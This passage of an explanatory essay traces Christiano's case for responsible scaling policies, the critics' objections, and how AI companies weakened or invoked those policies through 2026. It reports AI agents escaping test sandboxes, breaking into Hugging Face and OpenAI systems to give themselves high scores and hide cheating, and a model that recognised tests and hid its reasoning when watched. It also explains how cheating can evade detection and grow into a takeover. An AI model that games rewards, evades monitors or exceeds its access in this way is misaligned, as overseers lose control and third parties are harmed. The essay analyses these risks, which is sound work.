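Miotti and Wasil's first objection was also about the burden of proof. They argued that in most dangerous industries a company must show that its plans are safe, whereas RSPs let development continue until auditors show that a model is dangerous. Their description of RSPs fits Anthropic's rules for ASL-3 fairly well, but Anthropic expected to need an affirmative case for safety at ASL-4, and Christiano supported that. The disagreement was partly about timing. The critics wanted companies to prove safety before continuing development, while Christiano was describing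 how hard it would be to get anyone to require that in 2023.

Mowshowitz also doubted that models' abilities would grow smoothly enough for the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's tests to work. If a model jumped past the margin, Anthropic planned to update the policy, for example by testing more often. He thought such a jump would show that the whole model of risk was wrong. In his view, the company should from then on at least treat every system as one safety level higher than its tests indicated, and ideally stop scaling until it knew what had happened.

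He also praised parts of the policy, including Anthropic's promise to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. He noted that Anthropic ignored removable safeguards when it decided how dangerous a model was. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not lower its danger level, because someone who stole the model could cheaply undo that training.

### What happens after the alarm

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the companies' policies on the eve of the summit in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He called them "at least harmless" and hoped they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. He worried more about what people would do next than about tests missing something. He saw no plan for a situation in which the leading companies announce that they can't proceed safely and small research groups are not far behind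 them. He also did not expect the companies' problems to be easy to fix.

Soares thought no responsible scaling of the most advanced systems was possible at the time, because any technical step towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. He would have been less worried if companies had promised not to scale unless certain conditions made it necessary, but they were scaling by default and naming vague conditions for stopping. He gave every company he reviewed an F, though he thought Anthropic's policy was the best and Meta's the worst. He suggested that independent actuaries assess the risk from each company. In principle, the companies would immediately pay an insurance premium to everyone they endangered.

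Soares criticised the companies and the government's requests, and did not mention Christiano's argument. Christiano would have agreed with much of the criticism, since he also thought that almost all the danger came from failing to manage risks after they appeared. Christiano's answer to the small groups was international regulation, with export controls on countries that stayed out. He also argued that after leading developers had halted and studied dangerous systems for years, anyone who claimed to have solved safety alone would face "extreme scrutiny". This assumes that the people checking the claim can recognise a good solution, and Soares doubted that companies or regulators could judge progress in alignment at all.

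Critics also complained that nobody knew which protections would be good enough for the most capable systems. Anthropic had promised only to define ASL-4 before it moved beyond ASL-3. Mowshowitz called this an IOU, and a defender of the policy agreed that it was one. In an online discussion, a critic pointed out that Anthropic had committed to publishing something about ASL-4, but not to any particular protection. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* wanted such plans to carry a blunt disclaimer that their makers could not yet prevent people from dying and had "no 9's to give", meaning that they could not offer anything like the 99.9% reliability that engineers promise in other fields.

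Christiano accepted this gap too, and had already asked Anthropic to fill it. But Miotti and Wasil went too far when they wrote that RSPs need not specify whether a company will pause after finding a dangerous ability. METR's framework included that question, and Anthropic answered it in its policy.

### The dispute over the tenfold claim

One commenter on Christiano's essay thought his claim that a very good RSP could cut risk tenfold was "wild", because the outcome depends mainly on how hard alignment is. The commenter argued that ordinary effort will solve alignment if it is easy, and that a few extra years won't be enough if it is extremely hard. An RSP would then change the outcome only if the difficulty falls somewhere in between, which the commenter thought somewhat unlikely.

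Christiano's answer was that he assumed international regulation and, if necessary, a much longer pause, and that his figure reflected the chance of a clear warning. The two estimates differ so much because they concern different steps. If *w* is the chance of a clear warning in time, and *r* is the chance that people then prevent the catastrophe, the policy removes *w* × *r* of the risk. It therefore reduces the risk by a factor of

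1 / (1 − *w* × *r*).

| Chance of a warning in time | Response always works | Response works half the time | Response works one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

If the chance of a warning is 75%, even a perfect response reduces the risk only fourfold. Better warnings make almost no difference in the last column, which is close to the commenter's view. The commenter at first thought the thousandfold increase in alignment effort that Christiano hoped for had only about a 5% chance of changing the outcome, and later raised that to perhaps 20%.

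Another participant argued that regulation can have very large effects, citing nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety. The Netherlands reportedly has a rate of fatal workplace accidents about 17 times lower than the United States, though the participant did not know how much of that difference was due to regulation. The commenter, partly persuaded, withdrew the argument that such large effects are implausible in general and raised their own estimate of the reduction from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. The formula gives 1.25 if a warning is certain and the response works one time in five. But regulators of medicines and workplaces learn from accidents that society survives, and that may not be possible with superhuman AI.

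Christiano strongly disagreed that so much extra effort and a pause of many years would achieve little. But he was sympathetic to the view that more than 10% of the risk comes from cases where people can avoid catastrophe only by developing AI in a fundamentally different way. If an RSP did nothing in those cases, his figure of a tenfold reduction would be impossible even with perfect warnings. He thought it plausible that strict rules would make the dangerous kinds of AI impractical and push developers towards safer ones. The policy would then have to redirect the whole field as well as stop it.

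The two also disagreed about what could go wrong during a long pause. The commenter thought that flagging 90% of unsafe systems was not enough, and pointed out that a stricter standard would lengthen the pause. The commenter also worried that a model could pass every test and be released, then be made dangerous with new training methods or tools. Christiano's rules would apply to a model's capabilities, whatever its size, but this doesn't help much if nobody can withdraw a model that has already spread.

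The commenter's pessimism applied almost as much to a treaty. They estimated that a strong international treaty would cut the risk from about 60% to 50%, a factor of only 1.2, though they withdrew the estimate in March 2026. Christiano noted that people who wanted an immediate, indefinite pause must be much more hopeful than the commenter about holding AI back. A critic who objects to RSPs because a long pause would be difficult can't consistently propose a longer one.

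### Whether voluntary promises weaken the case for law

Campos thought an extremely ambitious RSP might be good law, but he expected companies to lobby for a weaker one and politicians to struggle to tell the two apart, because the differences were in details that nobody had quantified. The weak version would also be attractive because it seemed to offer safety without slowing anything down. Supporters said the first policies would improve over time, but Campos wanted evidence that any industry had improved its rules that much within five years. Aviation had done it, but over decades and after many crashes.

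Hubinger replied that new opportunities to pass laws would keep appearing as AI became more important to the economy. He thought Campos's view made sense only if AI was about to advance so quickly that governments would get no second chance. Christiano and Yudkowsky have much the same disagreement over takeoff.

Christiano called for regulation in the same essay, so the charge that he wanted companies to police themselves is wrong. The critics could still be right about the effect of what he proposed, and he had little evidence of his own about that effect.

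Mowshowitz criticized the policies but welcomed their publication. In *On the UK Summit*, he called the pressure on companies to publish them "an excellent development" because people could now see which companies were more responsible and push for more, a benefit Christiano had predicted.

Campos wanted METR to state prominently that RSPs were not its recommendation for public policy. METR met part of this request the day after his post, when it added a clarification about regulation. Collman went further in a comment quoted in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*, saying that everyone with significant influence on policy should know that a pause is believed to be the ideal solution, and that the only arguments against it are about whether it can be achieved in the right form. He thought a pause would become much less likely if METR and the companies didn't say so.

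A defender of RSPs answered that movements suffer when scientists have to endorse the most extreme policy, and compared this to requiring every climate scientist to call for the end of capitalism. The critics replied that they objected to people who thought a pause would be best but kept quiet because it seemed unlikely to happen. They weren't asking people who thought a pause would go badly to endorse one.

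Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour went further in an online essay, accusing people in AI safety of "publicly lying", with RSPs as the newest example. They meant that many supporters were much louder about RSPs than about their private belief that a saner world would stop all progress towards AGI. One reader described a truck used in the campaign, which displayed a video of Christiano and the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control", and took it as a personal attack on him.

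Critics could fairly object to Christiano's emphasis, but they could not fairly accuse him of lying. He said openly that a strict global pause would be safer than even very good RSPs. He made this the last of the five points in his summary, after four about the merits and limits of RSPs, and immediately added that a pause would be difficult and costly.

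## What became of the commitments, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, six months after Christiano published his case for responsible scaling policies, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to NIST (2024), his duties included advising on how to test the most advanced models and make them safer. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

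A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. It cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge. Ars Technica, in an article quoted on Slashdot, called the objections "rumors" and VentureBeat's report controversial. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence of a "revolt", though some staff may well have objected. The Ars Technica article also introduced Christiano as the man who predicted a 50% chance of "doom", a reference to a podcast remark he had tried to clarify a year earlier.

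He then said little in public about AI strategy until 2026, so there is no record of how he judged the changes to companies' policies as they happened.

### The policies spread, and the first rules go

METR had hoped in 2023 that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments that same month made stronger written promises. They agreed to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. This was very close to the conditional promise Christiano had argued for, although each company could choose its own limit and the commitments were voluntary.

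Anthropic started loosening its own rules that autumn. Anthropic lists the changes in the policy's change log:

- In October 2024 it stopped requiring ASL-3 protections automatically for a model that could copy itself and survive without help. Such a model would now only get more tests, while Anthropic sped up work on stronger protections.
- In the same revision it allowed up to six months of improvements between full rounds of testing, instead of three. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.
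- In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.
- In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections, it decided that these did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. But in March 2025 it also dropped the promise that critics had called an IOU for ASL-4, and Christiano had praised the rule behind that promise.

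OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, also demoted self-replication to a subject for research and removed the threshold that required protections. Christiano had recommended testing for self-replication as an early warning in 2023, but less than two years later neither company was using the test that way.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's revised framework has two capability thresholds. A model at "High" makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

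The revision also covered what OpenAI might do if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards: "we may adjust our requirements" (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Before changing the safeguards it requires, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it was.

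OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, blocking the same help in another's prevents fewer attacks.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, later gave its wording as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which is a paraphrase that omits all the conditions. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met those conditions, and the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival is careless. METR's 2023 clause was harder to meet because it required the company to admit openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

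### Anthropic gives up the promise to pause

Anthropic's change was larger. Until February 2026 it had promised, in its own summary, "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the 2023 wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

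Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic set the threshold for this capability at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of the model's alignment, and published reports reviewed by at least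 one outside expert.

A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which depend on Anthropic's competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

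So Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation that people who worry about an AI race most expect. It must still publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, and Anthropic still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic argued in the introduction to version 3.0 that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added in a post the same day that government action had been slow and that politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It thought some protections it had planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, had described security against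 the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's other reason was that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of their helping with weapons was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

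Anthropic had added the ASL-3 protections anyway, as a precaution. They came before any irreversible catastrophe, which partly confirms Christiano's estimate of "well over 90%" that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger first. He had also expected evidence of danger to become clear enough to persuade doubters, but Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for anyone else to act.

### Karnofsky's defence

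Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the original idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took significant responsibility for the change and said he was enthusiastic about it.

He thought the old policy had worked where its goal was ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believed it wouldn't have done so without something like an RSP. The work involved many departments with different priorities, and a public goal made it possible to coordinate them. This supports Christiano's view that a written condition makes safety work urgent.

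The ASL-4 goal, by contrast, seemed so distant that it stopped motivating people. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to secure a model against states by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Staff also knew that declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

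Christiano had said that everyone who wants the next model has a reason to finish the security work it depends on. But they also have a reason to conclude that the model doesn't need that work, which is a serious problem for his argument. Independent testers could reduce this temptation, and Christiano had wanted effective independent oversight in 2023. Anthropic reduced the temptation by no longer making the next model wait for the security work. Karnofsky hoped that public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews would still make people meet the new goals, but he called this an open question.

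Karnofsky also said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He did not think responsible companies should slow down when others wouldn't, and he regretted that the original policy had seemed to promise this. Readers had good reason to take it that way, because Evan Hubinger, who helped draft the policy, had defended it in 2023 under the title "RSPs are pauses done right".

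Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky answered this kind of criticism by pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But in 2023 Anthropic had described the exception as an extreme emergency, which is a much stronger reason than ordinary competition.

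Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI tested the prediction within six months.

### Astra crosses a written threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general aim. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

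Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Christiano had argued for this kind of response in 2023.

OpenAI confirmed the result on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. On a newer set of 20 serious flaws, it found and used two that nobody had known about. In tests run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough for release and began rolling Astra out on 3 September, limiting who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

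Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is less clear. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards the model needed. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls, which it was still putting in place. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work. One could argue that the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify. If so, OpenAI specified them only after a model had become Critical, which a policy made in advance was supposed to prevent.

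Rodriguez said that outside testers found Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to her, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In OpenAI's own tests, an earlier model tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. That result is less reassuring if Astra often recognises a test, a problem Christiano foresaw in 2023.

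### Pauses that no threshold triggered

Most of the other pauses in 2026 had different causes. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped some of its models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

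OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. In "Path to Astra", OpenAI connects the two-week pause to the incident alone. OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer, until 28 August, while it set higher standards for security and safety.

The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that escaped its restrictions during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September escape in which a model used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing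 the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI was therefore acting on tests of what a model *would* do. In 2023, Hubinger had thought nobody yet knew how to run such tests.

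Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In late August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

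| What stopped or slowed in 2026 | Main trigger |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: some models' use of code and internet tools, July | Incident |
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models for release | Incident, with Astra's abilities as a further reason |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Written threshold |
| OpenAI: its largest training run, until 28 August | Both |
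| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training, August | Probably incidents |
| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models, September | Incident |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests |
| Anthropic: six-week delay to new models | Unclear, but not an incident according to Anthropic |

The written threshold clearly caused one of these delays and contributed to two more. The longest delay it contributed to ended three weeks after the announcement about Astra. If "significant" means months, Karnofsky's prediction has held. But the delays took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing as the models it monitored.

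The Hugging Face incident also supports the critics who had worried about dangers below the thresholds. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classed any earlier model as Critical, the level at which its framework required the strongest protections during development. So OpenAI's agents broke into a real company before any model had reached that level. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The incident fits Christiano's premise that warning signs would appear before a catastrophe, since the break-in was far from catastrophic, but this warning came from an accident rather than a test.

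OpenAI has since put more weight on positive evidence of safety. It now requires "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Anthropic's version 3.0 also replaced fixed lists of protections for future models with a requirement for a strong argument for safety. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil wanted companies to carry this burden of proof, but they are unlikely to have wanted the companies to judge the arguments themselves.

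### What passed into law

Laws followed, as Christiano had hoped, and Anthropic says the principles behind the companies' voluntary policies helped inform them. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish one, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In 2025 it published a code of practice that explains how they can comply.

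The European code comes closest to Christiano's idea. A company that signs it agrees to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the company writes the criteria for that judgement itself. Karnofsky thought no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. He had found that policymakers cared enormously about whether a rule would slow the industry, so it was much easier to require what companies already did.

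This makes the loosening of voluntary policies more important, because if laws mostly copy what companies do, a promise that companies abandon is unlikely to become law. Karnofsky considered this objection and thought the effect could go either way. Regulators might dismiss the industry's recommendations as empty talk, or they might decide they can't leave safety to the companies. He thought both reactions would be largely correct.

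The companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its RSP. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may go further than the law requires. A company can promise more in a voluntary document, but it can also withdraw the promise more easily.

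### A common threshold, December 2026

On 1 December 2026, hours after Anthropic's head Dario Amodei proposed legislation, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that all companies share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a company about to cross one would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom reports that OpenAI presented its own pause as a sacrifice made without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Shared rules would remove that disadvantage, which is why Christiano had wanted governments to set them.

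OpenAI proposed to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4, so a lower perplexity means a better model.

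Perplexity is easy to calculate and improves fairly steadily, which helps when a company has to stop before it reaches a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that figures from different labs are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Christiano had raised a related problem in 2023, that skill at predicting words doesn't show how much useful research a model can do. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

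## His new estimate of the risk, autumn 2026

By the time OpenAI proposed common limits in December 2026, Christiano had been warning for almost three months that AI companies could soon lose control of what they were building. He began on 9 September, in a short statement about joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton co-founded, and Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him again. He spoke for himself, not for OpenAI.

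### The new figures and their conditions

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These "all-things-considered" estimates allowed for people's likely responses to the danger. They imply that he expected the annual risk to rise, from 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the next two if the first passes safely.

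He gave no such percentage in his first lecture, on 9 November. According to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk even in the next six to 12 months. He said that after a takeover, anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

He then said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He didn't give a date for this estimate. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he didn't expect AI to be developed in the fastest way possible, but he thought the risk would still be "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses.

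As in 2023, some news reports left out the condition on his estimate. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reported that he had compared the chance of a takeover in the coming years to a coin toss. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) explained that the comparison applied only to the fastest path.

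Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. That could be true even if they probably wouldn't die that way. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If *p* is the chance of dying because of AI, cancer accounts for a quarter of the remaining 1 − *p*, so AI is the likelier cause if *p* is above 20%. In 2023, Christiano had also estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI.

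The interview with Patel came out on 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted long passages of it in his newsletter. Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

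These figures are reasonably consistent. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence multiplied by an even chance of takeover gives about 17%, which is significantly more than 10%. Christiano did not derive his estimate this way, and the even chance of takeover was not limited to cases where superintelligence arrives within a year.

It is less clear whether his one-year estimate rose between September and November. People often compare small risks by their ratio, and by that measure 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, because 4% is four times 1% while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. His November remark could therefore describe nearly the same risk as in September, even though 4% is closer to 1% in absolute terms. But he did become more worried about how fast AI might improve, so his estimate probably rose somewhat.

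### From cheating to takeover

In his first lecture, Christiano explained why AI systems might try to take over. Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. He argued that this can produce systems that want high scores, whether or not they do what their developers intended. Some will find that cheating is the easiest way to get them, like the simulated robot in 2017 that only appeared to grasp an object.

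Developers can penalise cheating when they catch it, but this also rewards the system for hiding it better. Suppose honest work scores 60 points, undetected cheating scores 100 and detected cheating scores zero. If developers catch half of all cheating, it averages 50 points, less than honest work. If the system learns to hide its cheating so well that they catch only a fifth, cheating averages 80. In this example, training favours cheating whenever developers catch less than 40% of it. Developers may therefore detect less cheating even as the system cheats more.

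Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2022 about training a system against a detector of bad thoughts, and Christiano didn't answer him then. By 2026, part of Christiano's own argument was that penalizing AI systems for cheating could train them to cheat more subtly.

His explanation of why AI would seek power had also changed. In the second of his 2019 stories, systems that wanted influence behaved well to earn high scores and trust. In his 2026 account, systems want high scores and may seek influence to get them. This version needs less speculation about hidden goals, because the desire for a high score comes directly from what developers reward.

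A system that has cheated on a task may go on to resist people, because it could lose its score if somebody finds out. According to El Diario de Sonora, Christiano said such systems would prefer that everything people rely on had been hacked or manipulated, or that people were distracted and fewer of them were paying attention. He thought a group of AI agents might take over a company, spread through the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. Each success would give the group more resources for the next, until people could no longer stop it.

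Christiano thought developers' countermeasures were promising but incomplete. Developers can use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, or monitor the reasoning a model writes down while it works. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he said nobody had yet shown that these methods work on advanced systems.

He was not very confident in his own earlier or current work either. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he told journalists in October that RLHF was extremely difficult to scale and would "probably break down at some point". The Alignment Research Center was working on an alternative, but he put the alternative's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. In 2021 he had given about even odds of finding a method that looked on paper as if it should align powerful systems. The newer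 estimate is much lower, though the two may be based on different definitions of success.

### What the Hugging Face incident lacked

Christiano's main example of how cheating might escalate was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. In his account, the agents found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks and realised they would be penalised if their evaluators noticed. They got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI evaluated them. Within a week they had also taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

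Christiano said that a year earlier he would have agreed that this sounded like wild science fiction. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that they did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

Christiano asked what would happen if systems built in 2028 failed in the same way. Stronger systems might escape more easily and anticipate attempts to stop them. They might also do work that a company relied on, which would make them hard to shut down. He thought there was a reasonable chance that such a failure would permanently end human control.

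The incident is strong evidence for the first half of his argument, because many agents trained to get high scores broke rules and attacked a real company to get them. It is much weaker evidence for the second half, because the missing steps are the difference between an embarrassing security failure and a takeover. Christiano acknowledged in October that such incidents had so far caused only "very small-scale harms".

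It also only partly matches what he said in 2019 would make him more pessimistic, which was an AI system that behaved well to gain people's trust and meant to betray them later. The July agents hid their cheating to protect a score, which is deceptive, but Christiano's account contains no sign that they had been waiting for a chance to seize power.

He also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude tried to insert malicious code into a publicly available software package. This suggests that the problem is not confined to one company, but this too happened in a test and was not a bid for power.

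### How AI research could speed itself up

Christiano's second lecture, on 10 November, was about how soon AI could be strong enough to win such a conflict. The central idea was already in his September statement. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast was "extremely uncertain", and he thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years.

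Once AI does all the research, each improvement provides more and better AI researchers to find the next one. Progress does not necessarily accelerate, however, because later discoveries take more work. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in 12 months, so that twice as much research labour is available for the next doubling. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the next will take nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each takes two and a half times as much work, the next will take 15 months, and each later one will take longer still. Shortages of computing power for experiments would slow progress in both cases.

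Christiano thought the evidence was very uncertain but suggested the feedback might be strong enough to overcome these limits. If so, he thought the first six months of full automation could bring more progress in AI methods than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed this would produce superintelligence. If developers built it without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently and thought most of them could die.

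Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This is compatible with Christiano's forecast, since he was mainly describing what might happen once AI could do all the research. But it matters for a one-year estimate, because AI would have to go from helping researchers to sustaining its own progress within that year.

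Two months before his lectures, Christiano had put the chance of sustained acceleration at 50%. By 10 November he had raised it to about two thirds, although Infobae reports that he had low confidence in the data. He told Patel that he had changed his mind because of how well AI was doing research in mathematics and computer science, and because of new measurements from Anthropic.

Christiano thought AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous ten years. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as calling this an "extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar month. He accepted that machine learning was messier than mathematics and depended more on computing power, but it was also receiving much more attention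 and money.

This comparison is suggestive, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof at once, whereas a researcher with a new training method may have to train a large model to see whether it works. According to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, many with proofs a computer could check, but warned that the others might contain errors.

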